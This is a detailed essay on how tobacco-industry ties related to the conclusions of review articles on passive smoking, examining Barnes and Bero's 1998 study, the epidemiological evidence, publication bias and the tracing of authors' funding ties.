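# Tobacco-industry ties and the conclusions of review articles on passive smoking, and whether AI risk reviews can be tested the same way

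## Secondhand smoke and the reviews that disagreed about it

Passive smoking means breathing in other people's tobacco smoke, which is also called secondhand smoke or, in older papers, environmental tobacco smoke. The smoke comes from the burning end of the cigarette and from the smoker's lungs. From the 1970s onward, scientists argued over whether passive smoking makes non-smokers ill. Many gave their answer in review articles, which summarise and judge existing studies instead of reporting a new one. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 such reviews from 1980 to 1995. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

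The details of the smoking case determine how much that gap proves and whether anyone could run the same test on reviews of AI risks. The first detail to consider is how strong the evidence of harm was when the reviewers wrote.

### A small risk that was hard to measure

Non-smokers inhale the same chemicals from other people's smoke as smokers do, but in smaller amounts, so two British epidemiologists, Peto and Doll (1986), took it as given in *Passive smoking* that this exposure causes some lung cancers. The number was hard to estimate. One way was to extrapolate from the risk to smokers. Urine tests in Britain suggested that the non-smoking husband or wife of a smoker absorbed about as much nicotine as a tenth of a cigarette a day would deliver. If risk rises in proportion to dose, that exposure would increase lung cancer risk by roughly 10%. Peto and Doll did not trust this figure, because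 risk may not be proportional at low doses and nicotine is a poor guide to the other chemicals in the smoke. Some highly carcinogenic nitrosamines, for example, can be up to 100 times more concentrated in the smoke from the burning tip than in the smoke a smoker draws in. A reliable estimate therefore required counting cancers among non-smokers directly.

Lung cancer is rare among non-smokers. In the Japanese study described below, it killed about 9 in every 100,000 non-smoking wives of non-smokers each year, so a 20% rise would add fewer than two deaths per 100,000. A study has to be very large or very long to detect that. One British study from 1986 had only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. It gave a relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) of 1.1, with confidence limits of 0.5 and 2.4, so the data were compatible with anything from half the risk to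 more than double.

Researchers also had no measurements of how much smoke these people had breathed over several decades. Most compared non-smokers who had a smoking spouse with non-smokers who did not. This comparison introduces two errors with opposite effects. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so some of the "non-smoking" wives of smokers will have been smokers or ex-smokers who did not say so. Active smoking raises the risk of lung cancer far more than passive smoking does, so a modest number of these women could produce an apparent effect even if passive smoking had none. On the other hand, everyone breathed some smoke whatever their spouse did, which reduces any difference in risk between the groups. Peto and Doll named both errors but did not settle which was larger. Reviewers therefore had a respectable argument available whether they were inclined to doubt the risk or to believe in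 it.

### From Hirayama to the consensus reports

In late 1965, about 1,500 interviewers collected a one-page questionnaire from some 95% of the residents aged 40 and over in 29 Japanese health districts (Akiba and Kinjo, 2020, *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*). Husbands and wives answered separately, so Takeshi Hirayama, an epidemiologist at Japan's National Cancer Centre, could group 91,540 non-smoking wives by their husbands' own reports of smoking. In *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*, he tracked deaths among these women over 14 years.

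He counted 174 deaths from lung cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 wives was 8.7 if the husband smoked occasionally or not at all, 14.0 if he had quit or smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day, and 18.1 if he smoked 20 or more. The second and third rates were 1.61 and 2.08 times the first. Chance would rarely produce such a steady increase (p was about 0.001).

Hirayama also looked for signs that smokers' households were generally unhealthier. The husbands' drinking made no significant difference to their wives' risk of lung cancer, and smokers' wives did not die more often of stomach or cervical cancer. They did not die more often of heart disease either, which is odd, since heart disease now makes up the largest part of the estimated harm from passive smoking.

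Hirayama's paper came out in January 1981. A Greek and an American study published at about the same time also found a higher risk, though the American result was not statistically significant. Most later estimates were lower than Hirayama's. In 1986 Peto and Doll judged the published studies consistent with a 20–50% increase in risk but still called the evidence "equivocal".

In 1982 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, found too little evidence to conclude that passive smoking causes lung cancer. By 1986 there were 13 studies, according to Ong and Glantz in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time*, and the Surgeon General concluded that passive smoking causes disease, "including lung cancer, in healthy nonsmokers". The US National Academy of Sciences agreed within weeks.

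In 1992 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put secondhand smoke in Group A, its class for human carcinogens. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the 1998 study and is therefore a party to the argument, describes the industry's response in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. The industry attacked the EPA's choice of studies and its statistics. The agency revised its report where it thought the criticisms were valid, and the industry later won a court case against it on procedural grounds.

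The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) began a large European study in 1988 and published the results in 1998. It estimated that lung cancer risk was 16% higher for non-smokers married to smokers and 17% higher for those who breathed smoke at work. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own, but both were close to the lower end of what Peto and Doll had expected. The results were published too late for any of the 106 reviews to include them.

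The dates matter for judging those reviews. An author who called the case unproven in 1982 agreed with the Surgeon General, but one who called passive smoking harmless in 1993 contradicted the Surgeon General, the National Academy and the EPA.

### Where the evidence stands now

More studies have made the lung cancer estimate firmer but not much larger. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, gathered 16 meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies into a single estimate. The one on lung cancer drew on 55 studies and found that passive smoking was associated with 27% higher odds of the disease (confidence limits 17% and 37%). Cao and colleagues found no significant association for eight of the 25 conditions they covered, including breast cancer.

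Flor, Anderson and colleagues (2026) give the newest global figures in *Global, regional, and national prevalence of second-hand smoke and attributable disease burden*. They estimate that 2.71 billion people breathed secondhand smoke at home or at work in 2023, and that it caused 1.66 million deaths that year. They also note that nobody has found a safe level of exposure.

Their risk estimates come from a deliberately conservative method called Burden of Proof. Analysts pool the studies, widen the range of uncertainty to allow for disagreement between them, and report the smallest effect within that range. By this method, secondhand smoke raises the risk of heart disease by at least about 8% and the risk of lung cancer by at least about 1%. Both links are rated two stars out of five, which means weak evidence. The central estimates are much higher, at 26% and 37% respectively. Flor and colleagues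 did not use the minimum estimates to count deaths, so their figure of 1.66 million is a best estimate.

The two-star rating describes how small and uneven the measured effects are. The analysts who assigned it still regard secondhand smoke as harmful beyond dispute, so quoting the two stars and the 1% to question that harm would be misleading. On present evidence, the reviews that called secondhand smoke harmless were wrong, but those that called the risk small or hard to measure were not.

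### What the industry stood to lose

Smokers can be left to choose a risk that falls only on them, but harm to their coworkers is a reason to ban smoking in the office. People who can't smoke at work smoke less, so these bans reduce cigarette sales. Bero traces the industry's worry about falling sales to the 1970s, before there was much evidence that secondhand smoke was harmful.

In a 1978 report on public attitudes, the Roper Organization, a polling firm, advised the Tobacco Institute, the trade association of the US cigarette makers, that the long-run "antidote" to the passive smoking issue was to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence that passive smoking is not harmful". This was three years before Hirayama's paper, and Roper was recommending a conclusion before the evidence for it had been found. Ten years later, the notes of an industry meeting in London recorded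 a Philip Morris proposal for teams of scientists in many countries to review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive".

The industry responded to Hirayama in the same way. Ong and Glantz describe an advertising campaign against his paper that cost millions of dollars and reached an estimated 80% of Americans, although the industry's scientists had privately concluded that he was right. Hong and Bero, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, document a quieter effort to produce a credible rival study. These authors are all committed critics of the industry, but they rely heavily on its internal papers, millions of which became public through lawsuits.

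Sometimes the industry only needed to circulate a result. The British study with the 47 patients received industry money under an agreement that Peto and Doll thought protected the scientists' independence. In June 1986 *The Times* reported the study with "no significant danger" in the headline and said that it involved over 12,000 people. Three days later the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council sent the article to every Member of Parliament. Peto, who worked at the institute where the study was done, objected that a study too small to show anything had been turned into a finding of safety, though he did not object to the research itself.

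### Why reviews mattered and how they could disagree

Few legislators will work through 13 epidemiological studies with overlapping margins of error. They want a review that tells them what the studies show together. Reviews were especially needed on passive smoking because hardly any single study was large enough to settle the question. *Effect of passive smoking on health*, a BMJ editorial, still made this point in 2003 and still described the health impact as "under dispute".

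Ong and Glantz credit the consensus reports with helping to pass clean indoor air laws, which protect non-smokers and make it easier for smokers to quit. Bero notes that policy is easier to make when experts agree, so a company that fears regulation gains from disagreement even if it never wins the argument.

Two reviewers could read the same studies and reach different conclusions without misreporting any of them. The British study, for example, found a relative risk of 1.1, with limits of 0.5 and 2.4. A reviewer who tallies the studies that reached statistical significance counts it as "no effect", along with the American study of 1981, and after enough of these concludes that nobody has shown any harm, which is easily mistaken for evidence that there is none. A reviewer who pools the numbers sees that 1.1 is compatible with a true risk of 1.3, and that most of the other studies also put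 the relative risk above 1. The two may also differ over how many of the wives they assume secretly smoked, or over which diseases to cover.

An ordinary review relies almost entirely on its author's judgement about how to search for studies, select them and weigh them. A sponsor's interest could influence that judgement, and so could an honest prior opinion. A systematic review leaves less room for either, because its authors state in advance how they will do all three.

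### Odds ratios and confounders

Testing whether industry ties and conclusions go together takes a little statistics, which an example can illustrate. Suppose twenty critics write about a restaurant. Ten ate free as guests of the owner, and eight of them praised the food. The other ten paid, and four of them praised it.

The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. The guests' odds of writing praise are 8 to 2, or 4, and the paying critics' odds are 4 to 6, or about 0.67. Dividing the guests' odds by the critics' gives an odds ratio of 6, but the guests were only twice as likely to write praise (80% against 40%), a relative risk of 2. The two measures are nearly equal when an outcome is rare, so an odds ratio for lung cancer can be read much like a relative risk. The odds ratio is far larger here because praise is common.

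Now suppose the owner mostly invited guests on Saturdays, when the head chef cooks. Perhaps the guests praised the food because it was better. The chef is then a confounder, a third factor that could produce the association between free meals and praise. Logistic regression is a way of dealing with this. It fits an equation to the data:

log(odds of praise) = a + b × (free meal) + c × (Saturday)

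"Free meal" and "Saturday" are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The number *b* measures the difference a free meal makes among critics who came on the same kind of day, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power *b* gives the odds ratio. If the chef explains the whole difference, *b* will be near zero and the odds ratio near 1. But the method can adjust only for what somebody recorded. If the owner also invited critics who already liked him, and nobody recorded it, the estimated effect of the free meal will include the effect of their goodwill.

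*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news item about the 1998 study published that same year, reported an odds ratio as a likelihood. It said that a review by authors with industry ties was "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless, but the 88 was an odds ratio from a logistic regression. In the study, 94% of the reviews by authors with ties reached that conclusion, compared with 13% of the others, a ratio of about seven.

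## Collecting the reviews and classifying their conclusions

Barnes and Bero began with the hypothesis that reviews calling passive smoking harmless would be of poor quality, come from symposium proceedings without peer review, and have authors with tobacco ties. A researcher with this hypothesis could confirm it by choosing reviews that fit or by interpreting ambiguous ones in its favor. The rules for choosing and classifying the reviews therefore matter as much as the later statistics.

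### Where the 106 reviews came from

Barnes and Bero searched MEDLINE and EMBASE, two large indexes of medical journals, for reviews published from 1980 to 1995. They also searched a database of symposium proceedings (published papers from scientific meetings) on passive smoking. A review qualified if its "stated or implied purpose" was to review the evidence linking passive smoking to at least one health outcome. They excluded articles that were not in English or did not focus specifically on the health effects of passive smoking.

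Because a review's purpose could be implied, choosing which articles to include required judgment. Very few of the 106 were systematic reviews, according to the BMJ, and an ordinary review often doesn't state its purpose or method. Someone had to decide whether a loosely argued article on indoor air counted as a review of health effects, and another team might have included 95 reviews or 120.

The language rule probably excluded some industry-backed reviews. Bero describes networks of industry consultants in Germany, Latin America and Asia, and at least one symposium report appeared only in Spanish. The searches were for articles, so they probably also missed book-length official reports, such as the Surgeon General's of 1986. Including those reports would have added more reviews to the "harmful" side, all by authors without industry ties.

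### Sorting the conclusions

Two assessors and one of the study's authors classified each review's conclusion. The assessors had training and a written protocol, and had disclosed no conflicts of interest. They did not know the study's hypotheses and could not see who had written each review. Hiding the names protects against misclassification, because a reader who knows that a review's author advised Philip Morris may take "not proven" to mean "harmless". The study's author knew the hypotheses, having helped to choose them.

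The classifiers judged that 39 of the 106 reviews, or 37%, concluded that passive smoking is not harmful. Some of the other 67 may not have concluded that it is harmful, since many reviews of a disputed subject call the evidence inconclusive. Barnes and Bero's abstract, the BMJ's news item and Bero's later account don't explain how the classifiers treated inconclusive reviews or those with mixed findings, such as harm to children's lungs but none to adults' hearts.

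How undecided reviews were classified matters because the industry often wanted only doubt. A reviewer could help keep "the controversy alive" without claiming that smoke was safe. If undecided reviews were classified as "not harmful", some of the 29 reviews in that group by authors with industry ties claimed less than the label suggests. If they went into the other group, all 29 denied the harm outright.

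If ten of the 29 "not harmful" reviews by authors with industry ties were really undecided, the share of tied authors' reviews that denied harm would fall from 94% to 61%, still far above the 13% for the others. For the gap to close, at least 25 of the 29 would have to be undecided, even if all ten "not harmful" reviews by authors without ties were outright denials. The gap is therefore fairly secure, but its meaning is less certain, because some of the tied authors may only have called the harm unproven.

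Bero used a finer scheme a year later in *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking* (Kennedy and Bero, 1999). Two coders read 272 newspaper and magazine articles and recorded separately whether each left the impression that passive smoking is a health hazard and whether it left the impression that the research was still controversial. They found the first impression in 94% of newspaper articles and 79% of magazine articles, and the second in 66% and 54%. At least 139 of the 272 articles must therefore have given both impressions. A single choice between "harmful" and "not harmful" would not have recorded that these articles also presented the research as controversial.

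For the scientific studies that the journalists cited, Kennedy and Bero also added a third category, "mixed", for inconclusive findings. Anyone repeating the 1998 study should use both methods, since they add little work and the coders in the press study agreed on 93% to 100% of their answers, depending on the question.

### What the symposium papers did to the pool

Symposium proceedings often skip peer review, so a search of journal indexes alone would have been easier to defend. Bero counted reports on 11 passive smoking symposia between 1965 and 1993. None of the reports had gone through peer review, and the tobacco industry or its affiliates had sponsored six of the symposia, two of them without explicit acknowledgement. Six reports came out as special issues of medical journals and the rest as books, so many of the papers looked like ordinary journal articles to a casual reader.

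*Sponsored Symposia on Environmental Tobacco-Smoke* (Bero, Galbraith and Rennie, 1994) compared all 297 articles from the symposia with a random sample of 100 journal articles on passive smoking from the same period.

| | Symposium articles | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Were reviews | 41% | 10% |
| Agreed with the industry that passive smoking is not harmful | 46% | 20% |
| Had authors with industry ties | 35% | 6% |
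| Assessed health effects | 22% | 49% |
| Disclosed their funding | 22% | 60% |

A pool that includes symposia therefore contains many more reviews, and many more authors with tobacco-industry ties, than one drawn from journals alone. Not all of the 122 symposium reviews were candidates for the 1998 study, though, because only about 65 symposium articles of any kind assessed health effects. At least 57 of the reviews must have been about something else.

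Barnes and Bero do not state in their abstract how many of the 106 reviews came from symposia, and Bero's later account includes neither a count nor a re-analysis without the symposium reviews. The 1994 figures allow a rough guess at an extreme case, in which authors with ties wrote 6% of the journal reviews, as they did of journal articles in general, and all 75 reviews by other authors came from journals. Journals would then have supplied only about five of the 31 reviews by tied authors, and symposia the other 26.

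In that case, removing the symposium papers would leave 80 reviews, five of them with industry ties. If all five called passive smoking harmless, along with the same ten of the other 75, then 15 of the 80 would do so. That is 19% instead of 37%, so the view would look much less common. Ties and conclusions would still be linked. If they were unrelated, all five tied reviews would fall among those 15 only about once in 8,000 times. If only four of the five called passive smoking harmless, a link at least that strong would occur by chance about once in 350 times.

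This guess assumes that tied authors wrote the same sort of review for journals as for symposia. Editors and referees might have made the journal reviews more cautious, or rejected the boldest. But Barnes and Bero included peer review in their regression, and it made no clear difference to the conclusions. So the association would probably have held in journals alone, but with a much wider margin of error.

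Barnes and Bero's suggestion that the industry may have been "flooding the scientific literature with large numbers of review articles" depends more heavily on the symposia. Authors with industry ties wrote 29% of the reviews in the pool, which does look like flooding, but in the extreme case above they wrote 6% of those in journals. Whether their reviews count as flooding the scientific literature depends on whether that literature includes sponsored conference volumes.

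There are decent arguments for and against including symposium articles. *Scientific quality of original research articles on environmental tobacco smoke* (Barnes and Bero, 1997) compared 68 symposium articles with 68 from peer-reviewed journals. The symposium articles were of poorer quality even after adjustment for design, topic, conclusion and acknowledged funding, and Barnes and Bero advised against using them in science, law or policy without an independent check. That is a reason to keep symposium papers out of a review of the evidence, but the 1998 study was about the reviewers, and people did use these papers. Bero notes that the industry's side cited them against risk assessments, often as if they were peer-reviewed, and that they appeared in the press. If a sponsor works mainly through conferences, a study that leaves out conferences will miss most of what the sponsor does.

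The best solution is to keep both kinds of paper and report their results separately. Papers from one meeting are not really independent either, because the same organiser invited all the speakers. Three reviews by one author are also not really independent, although they add three to a count of articles.

### Did journals suppress the null results?

The tobacco industry argued that publication bias skewed the set of original studies that reviewers drew on. Journal editors prefer statistically significant results, and scientists may not submit the others. If studies that found no significant effect go unpublished, a reviewer who accurately summarises the published ones will overstate the risk. When tobacco companies sued the EPA over its 1992 report, they claimed that biases including this one "could explain any association claimed by the EPA" between passive smoking and lung cancer.

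The argument offers an innocent explanation of the pattern in the 1998 study. Perhaps the reviewers with industry ties allowed for the missing studies and the others naively did not.

Bero, Glantz and Rennie (1994), in *Publication Bias and Public-Health Policy on Environmental Tobacco-Smoke*, replied by comparing original research in journals with original research in symposia. If journals were turning away null results, the symposia should have had noticeably more of them. Among articles with statistical analyses, 57% of those in journals and 47% of those in symposia reported significant results, a difference that chance could easily produce. Journals were evidently printing plenty of non-significant findings. (Bero's later account puts these at only about 20% of journal articles, which seems to confuse results with conclusions.)

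The conclusions differed much more than the results did. Of the original journal articles, 80% concluded that passive smoking was a health risk, compared with 51% of those in symposia. These percentages are not strictly comparable with those for the results, because only 54% of the original symposium articles used statistical tests. Still, the authors seem to have disagreed more about how to interpret their results than about the results themselves. Bero, Glantz and Rennie attributed most of the "not harmful" conclusions in symposia to review articles, where an author has the most freedom to interpret.

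To include unpublished studies, Misakian and Bero (1998), in *Publication Bias and Research on Passive Smoking*, contacted 89 funding organisations and obtained information from 76. They traced the scientists who had received money between 1981 and 1995 and interviewed 65 of them by telephone. These scientists had carried out 61 eligible studies of passive smoking in humans or animals, 14 of which were still unpublished. The median time to publication was five years for studies with non-significant results and three years for those with significant results.

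Bero went too far in taking the delay to mean that the industry's argument was "invalid". Null results did get published, but if they take two years longer, a reviewer at any given time sees too few of them. The shortage would have been worst in the early and middle 1980s, when there were few studies and new ones were arriving quickly.

Some statisticians tried to estimate the distortion from the published studies themselves. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its size. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true value, while large ones should cluster near it. A gap where small studies with low estimates should be suggests that some are missing. Givens, Smith and Tweedie (1997), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, found such a gap among 35 studies of non-smoking women with smoking husbands. Using a model, they estimated that around 20 studies were missing,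 about half with estimates below 1 and the rest with small, non-significant increases in risk.

Allowing for these studies cut the estimated excess risk by about a third. For the American studies alone, the relative risk fell from 1.17 to 1.10, with limits of 0.95 and 1.29, a range that now included no effect. This was the strongest statistical support for the industry's argument, although it supported a smaller risk much more than no risk.

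Hackshaw, Law and Wald (1997), in *The accumulated evidence on lung cancer and environmental tobacco smoke*, argued against the stronger claim that publication bias could explain the whole association. Of their 39 studies, seven showed a significant increase in risk. If passive smoking had no effect, only one study in 40 would show such an increase by chance, so it would take about 280 studies to produce seven. That would mean 241 studies went unpublished, which is absurd. A critical letter, *Passive smoking and lung cancer*, objected that this ruled out publication bias only as an explanation of the whole association. The objection is correct, because twenty unpublished studies are much more plausible than 241 and could still make the risk look larger than it is.

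The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke* (2006) rejected publication bias as an explanation. The statisticians Copas and Shi had reduced the relative risk from 1.25 to 1.15 by assuming that 40% of all lung cancer studies were unpublished. The Surgeon General called this assumption inappropriate because nobody had found the missing studies, and 40% does look too high. But Misakian and Bero had found 14 unpublished studies out of 61, or 23%, across all health effects, so it would also be a poor assumption that every study had been published.

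The Surgeon General's own pooled results provide a more convincing answer. Studies with 55 or fewer lung cancer cases gave a relative risk of 1.44, those with 56 to 99 cases gave 1.25, and those with 100 or more gave 1.18. Publication bias would produce this decline, because small studies with uninteresting results are the easiest to abandon. Other differences between small and large studies could produce it too. But a study with hundreds of patients is expensive and hard to leave unpublished, and the largest studies still showed an 18% increase in risk, with confidence limits of 8% and 29%.

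The industry had a fair point about the size of the risk, and a careful reviewer in 1990 could have used it to argue for a lower estimate. But that point did not justify concluding that passive smoking was harmless, and it cannot explain why authors with industry ties reached that conclusion so much more often than others.

### What made the reviews comparable

Barnes and Bero could compare 106 review articles because they all addressed more or less the same question, whether passive smoking makes non-smokers ill. The question was still broad, since a review could cover any disease. For example, a Californian state report concluded in 2005 that passive smoking causes breast cancer in younger women, according to Bero, but Cao and colleagues found no significant association ten years later. A review that looked only at breast cancer and found no effect might still be classified as concluding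 that passive smoking is "not harmful". Restricting the comparison to lung cancer would remove this problem but leave fewer reviews to compare.

The reviews' conclusions were also easy to classify. The industry had a known position, and Bero, Galbraith and Rennie coded articles for agreement with it. Regulators had to decide whether to class secondhand smoke as a hazard, so reviewers writing for them were under some pressure to take a side. The published figures do not show how many reviewers declined to do so.

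Reviewers working at the same time also had largely the same evidence. Of the 39 lung cancer studies that Hackshaw, Law and Wald collected, 29 were in peer-reviewed journals, which anyone could find in a medical library. Nearly all compared people with and without a smoking spouse, and their results could be expressed as a relative risk. The pooled estimate changed little as new studies were added. When two reviewers disagreed in 1990, the most likely reason was that they had selected or weighed the studies differently. Reviews from different years are harder to compare, because a reviewer writing in 1980 had not seen even Hirayama's paper.

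Finally, the large number of reviews mattered because exceptions were rare. Only two reviews by tied authors departed from the industry's position, and only ten by other authors shared it. A fifth as many reviews would have included about six by tied authors, quite possibly all agreeing with the industry, and misreading one conclusion would have changed that group's result by 17 percentage points instead of three.

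## Finding out which authors had tobacco ties

Readers can judge a review's conclusion from its text, but the text rarely discloses the author's sources of income. Barnes and Bero classed authors as tied to the tobacco industry if they were known to have received funding from it or taken part in activities it sponsored. The rule applies to the person, so a scientist who took a tobacco company grant for one project counts as tied even in a review that nobody funded.

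A review was counted among the 31 with known ties only if somebody found evidence of a tie, so the other 75 may include reviews by authors whose ties nobody found.

Barnes and Bero could learn little about tobacco ties from the reviews themselves. About three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, the BMJ reported, which leaves 26 or 27 that did. Even if all of those named a tobacco funder, Barnes and Bero must have found at least a few of the 31 ties some other way. A missing statement does not suggest that an author was hiding something. Writing a review takes time but little money, so many authors will have had no grant to disclose, and some journals did not ask for disclosure.

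### Where else to look

Someone searching for ties in the mid-1990s could start with the author's other publications, since a scientist who left out a tie in one journal might state it in another. Government hearings were a second source, because tobacco companies paid consultants to prepare testimony. For their 1994 comparison, Bero, Galbraith and Rennie found industry ties for half of the symposium authors they traced and for none of those who wrote the two American consensus reports of 1986. Their references include press articles, one headed "Indoor air consultants act as tobacco industry duckblind".

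Leaked company papers added ties that no author had made public. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on documents from the cigarette makers Brown and Williamson and British American Tobacco, which came from an anonymous source, Congress and the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer. According to Bero, the documents describe research, including reviews of the scientific literature, that tobacco companies' law firms paid for directly. An author paid this way could truthfully deny having a grant from a tobacco company.

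Most of the internal papers became public too late for the 1998 study. *Tobacco Company Set Up Network of Sympathetic Scientists* (1998), which the BMJ published the same day it covered that study, reported that Philip Morris had paid scientists across Europe to cast doubt on the risks of passive smoking. The article drew on confidential documents from the company's law firm that had just been released on the internet. The scientists included "an editor" of the *Lancet* and an adviser to a committee of the British Parliament. If any of them had written one of the 106 reviews, Barnes and Bero could easily have put it in the comparison group.

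Company documents also need careful reading. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* used them to argue that R.J. Reynolds had helped design and carry out a study of people's exposure to secondhand smoke, and that the scientists had never clearly disclosed this. The study's main author, Jenkins (2007), objected in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke* that its critics had relied on internet searches and had perhaps selected what suited them. For instance, the critics reported that one judge had barred Jenkins from relying on the study in testimony, but not that another judge had rejected a similar request less than six months later.

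That omission concerns how the study was treated in court and does not affect the evidence about Reynolds. Still, a search for ties should keep evidence that weakens a suspected tie as well as evidence that supports it.

### The Center for Indoor Air Research

Some ties were hard to recognise even when an author disclosed them. In 1988 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR), which became a large funder of research on indoor pollution. Few readers who saw that name in a disclosure would have connected it with tobacco companies.

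Barnes and Bero published a study of CIAR in 1996. A board of scientific advisers reviewed the projects that CIAR called "peer-reviewed". CIAR's directors, who were tobacco executives, reviewed the projects it called "special-reviewed". From 1989 to 1993 CIAR awarded $11.2 million through the scientists and $4.0 million, about a quarter of the total, through the executives.

Of the projects that went through the scientists, 70% examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the executives' projects concerned secondhand smoke, and most of the executives' projects measured exposure rather than health effects. Bero thinks the scientists' projects gave the industry credibility and drew attention to other pollutants. The executives' projects may have been meant to support the industry's frequent claim that people breathe in too little secondhand smoke to be seriously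 harmed.

The conclusions differed too. Most of the scientists' projects did not directly address whether secondhand smoke is harmful, while the executives' projects were more likely to produce evidence for use against smoking restrictions. Witnesses presented data from two of the executives' projects at federal hearings on workplace air, and from a third at a Congressional hearing on banning smoking on aircraft.

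Six CIAR-funded researchers testified at government hearings, and every statement they submitted supported the industry's position. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the industry was unlikely to put forward a researcher who disagreed. Some CIAR-funded researchers did disagree. Arthur Penn of New York University used CIAR money to show that tobacco smoke increased the build-up of plaque in the arteries of chickens, and CIAR then refused to fund any more of his work.

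The 1998 rule counted any CIAR grant as a tobacco tie. A chemist who measured a pollutant other than tobacco smoke with the scientific board's approval would count the same as a researcher the executives had picked to study smoke in offices.

### What authors left out

Peter Lee, a British statistician, published a 224-page book in 1992 that disputed the evidence on passive smoking. In his 1993 review of the book, *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, Law called it "misleading" that Lee had not mentioned his consultancy to the tobacco industry. Law was hardly neutral, since he later co-wrote the 1997 meta-analysis that defended the link between passive smoking and lung cancer. But he was right about the consultancy, as a note beside Lee's name on the 1998 letter *Passive smoking and lung cancer* stated that he "acts as a consultant to the tobacco industry".

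The book was probably not among the 106 reviews, but it shows how someone tracing industry ties who relied on one publication could put an industry consultant in the comparison group. A second publication could correct the mistake.

Even a disclosed tie may be much larger than it appears. In 1995 Lee published a study criticising research like Hirayama's and acknowledged financial support from several tobacco companies. Hong and Bero later found that a tobacco law firm had managed the project and an industry scientist had supervised it. The companies had not wanted the lawyers or the scientist named as authors.

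The most detailed case is a 2003 BMJ paper by James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat. The paper, which was original research rather than a review, found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and deaths from lung cancer or heart disease among Californians. Its statement on funding and competing interests was 305 words long, compared with an average of 127 for the other 20 research articles the journal published that month. Enstrom and Kabat named CIAR, said its money came mainly from tobacco companies, and said Enstrom had received industry funds "in recent years" because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere.

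Bero, Glantz and Hong compared this statement with 156 internal industry documents. They agreed that it was accurate and met the journal's rules, which covered relevant ties from the previous five years. But they found that Enstrom's ties went back much further. He first asked an industry research council for money in 1975, and the council began funding him in 1992. By 1996 he had spent three years consulting on passive smoking for a law firm on behalf of R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris. Philip Morris gave him $150,000 in 1997. CIAR then awarded $525,000 for the Californian study, under a programme that industry executives controlled.

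In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom (2007) called the attacks on his funding a distraction from his results. He wrote that the industry had no part in conducting the study or in writing or publishing the paper, and did not know about the paper until it appeared. Bero, Glantz and Hong did not show that anyone had altered his findings. However, the CIAR board had approved his proposal "with modifications", and he had apparently been encouraged at a meeting with industry officials to work with Kabat, with whom he had never published before. His denial does not rule out industry influence on the study's design or the choice of co-author.

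The published statement was enough to class Enstrom as tied in a yes-or-no classification, without this extra history. The documents would matter to someone who wanted to know how long the relationship had lasted, how much money was involved or what the sponsor did in return.

Bero, Glantz and Hong also cite evidence that some authors don't disclose relevant ties. Researchers checked 163 articles from four journals in which the lead and last authors had declared no conflicts, and found such ties in 13 (8%). Editors have little protection against undisclosed ties. In *Background must be examined*, McKee (2003) wrote that as a journal editor he had been "misled by an ostensibly independent scientist" who turned out to be a tobacco consultant.

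### One label for very different ties

The 1998 definition covers company employees, long-term consultants, professors with one grant and people who accepted a trip to a conference. Including conferences made sense because the industry's research council often paid scientists to prepare talks and attend. But someone who speaks at one conference has less to lose than an employee, whose job could be at risk. Organisers may also have invited speakers for views they already held.

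Whether Kabat had tobacco ties depends on the definition. Bero, Glantz and Hong found no evidence that he had received money directly from the industry, and he stated that he had taken none before 2002. Years earlier, though, he had co-written a review for a symposium whose organisers had industry affiliations. The review concluded that the lung cancer question needed further evaluation. He was a tied author at that point if the symposium counts as a sponsored activity, but not if only money counts.

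Research on other hazards suggests that these differences are large. In *Conflicts of Interest and Study Results* (2016), Friedman examined environmental health studies and recorded whether authors with a financial conflict worked for an organisation involved with the hazard. According to Lab Manager's *Public Health Researchers Paid by Industry or Military*, among studies with a conflict, 59% reported no risk when at least one author was such an employee, compared with 28.3% when none was. A single category for "tied" authors would have hidden this difference, though employment may not explain all of it, because employees may have studied safer exposures.

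Researchers tracing ties also have to compare the date of a review with the dates of its author's industry funding. In 1979 Enstrom published a review suggesting that pollution, including other people's tobacco smoke, might be raising lung cancer rates in non-smokers. Tobacco companies disliked it, and there is no record that they had given him any money by then. A researcher who looked him up after 1992 and ignored the dates would record him as an industry-tied author who had found evidence of harm.

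An author can acquire a tobacco tie without doing anything, if a tobacco company buys a firm the author is linked to. The Medical Republic's *Journals’ pages stained with tobacco* quotes a young researcher linked to Vectura, an inhaled-medicine maker bought by Philip Morris International. He hoped to become a paediatrician and found it "awkward" to have to declare a connection with a cigarette company.

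Anyone repeating the study should therefore record the kind of tie, the amount and the dates, and combine the categories only afterwards. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, an evaluation of the evidence that tobacco companies sent to a British consultation on cigarette packaging, offers a usable procedure. The evaluators looked for a disclosure in the company's submission, then in the cited work, and searched further if they found none. They also treated funding as a matter of degree, from partial to complete.

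### How mistakes distort the comparison

A missed tie puts an industry-funded author in the comparison group. If that author called passive smoking harmless, the comparison group will seem more sceptical of harm than it was, and the gap between the groups will shrink. Some of the ten "not harmful" reviews by authors without known ties may be such cases. A wrongly assigned tie usually shrinks the gap too, because most authors without ties did not call passive smoking harmless, and adding one of them to the tied group lowers the share of that group that did.

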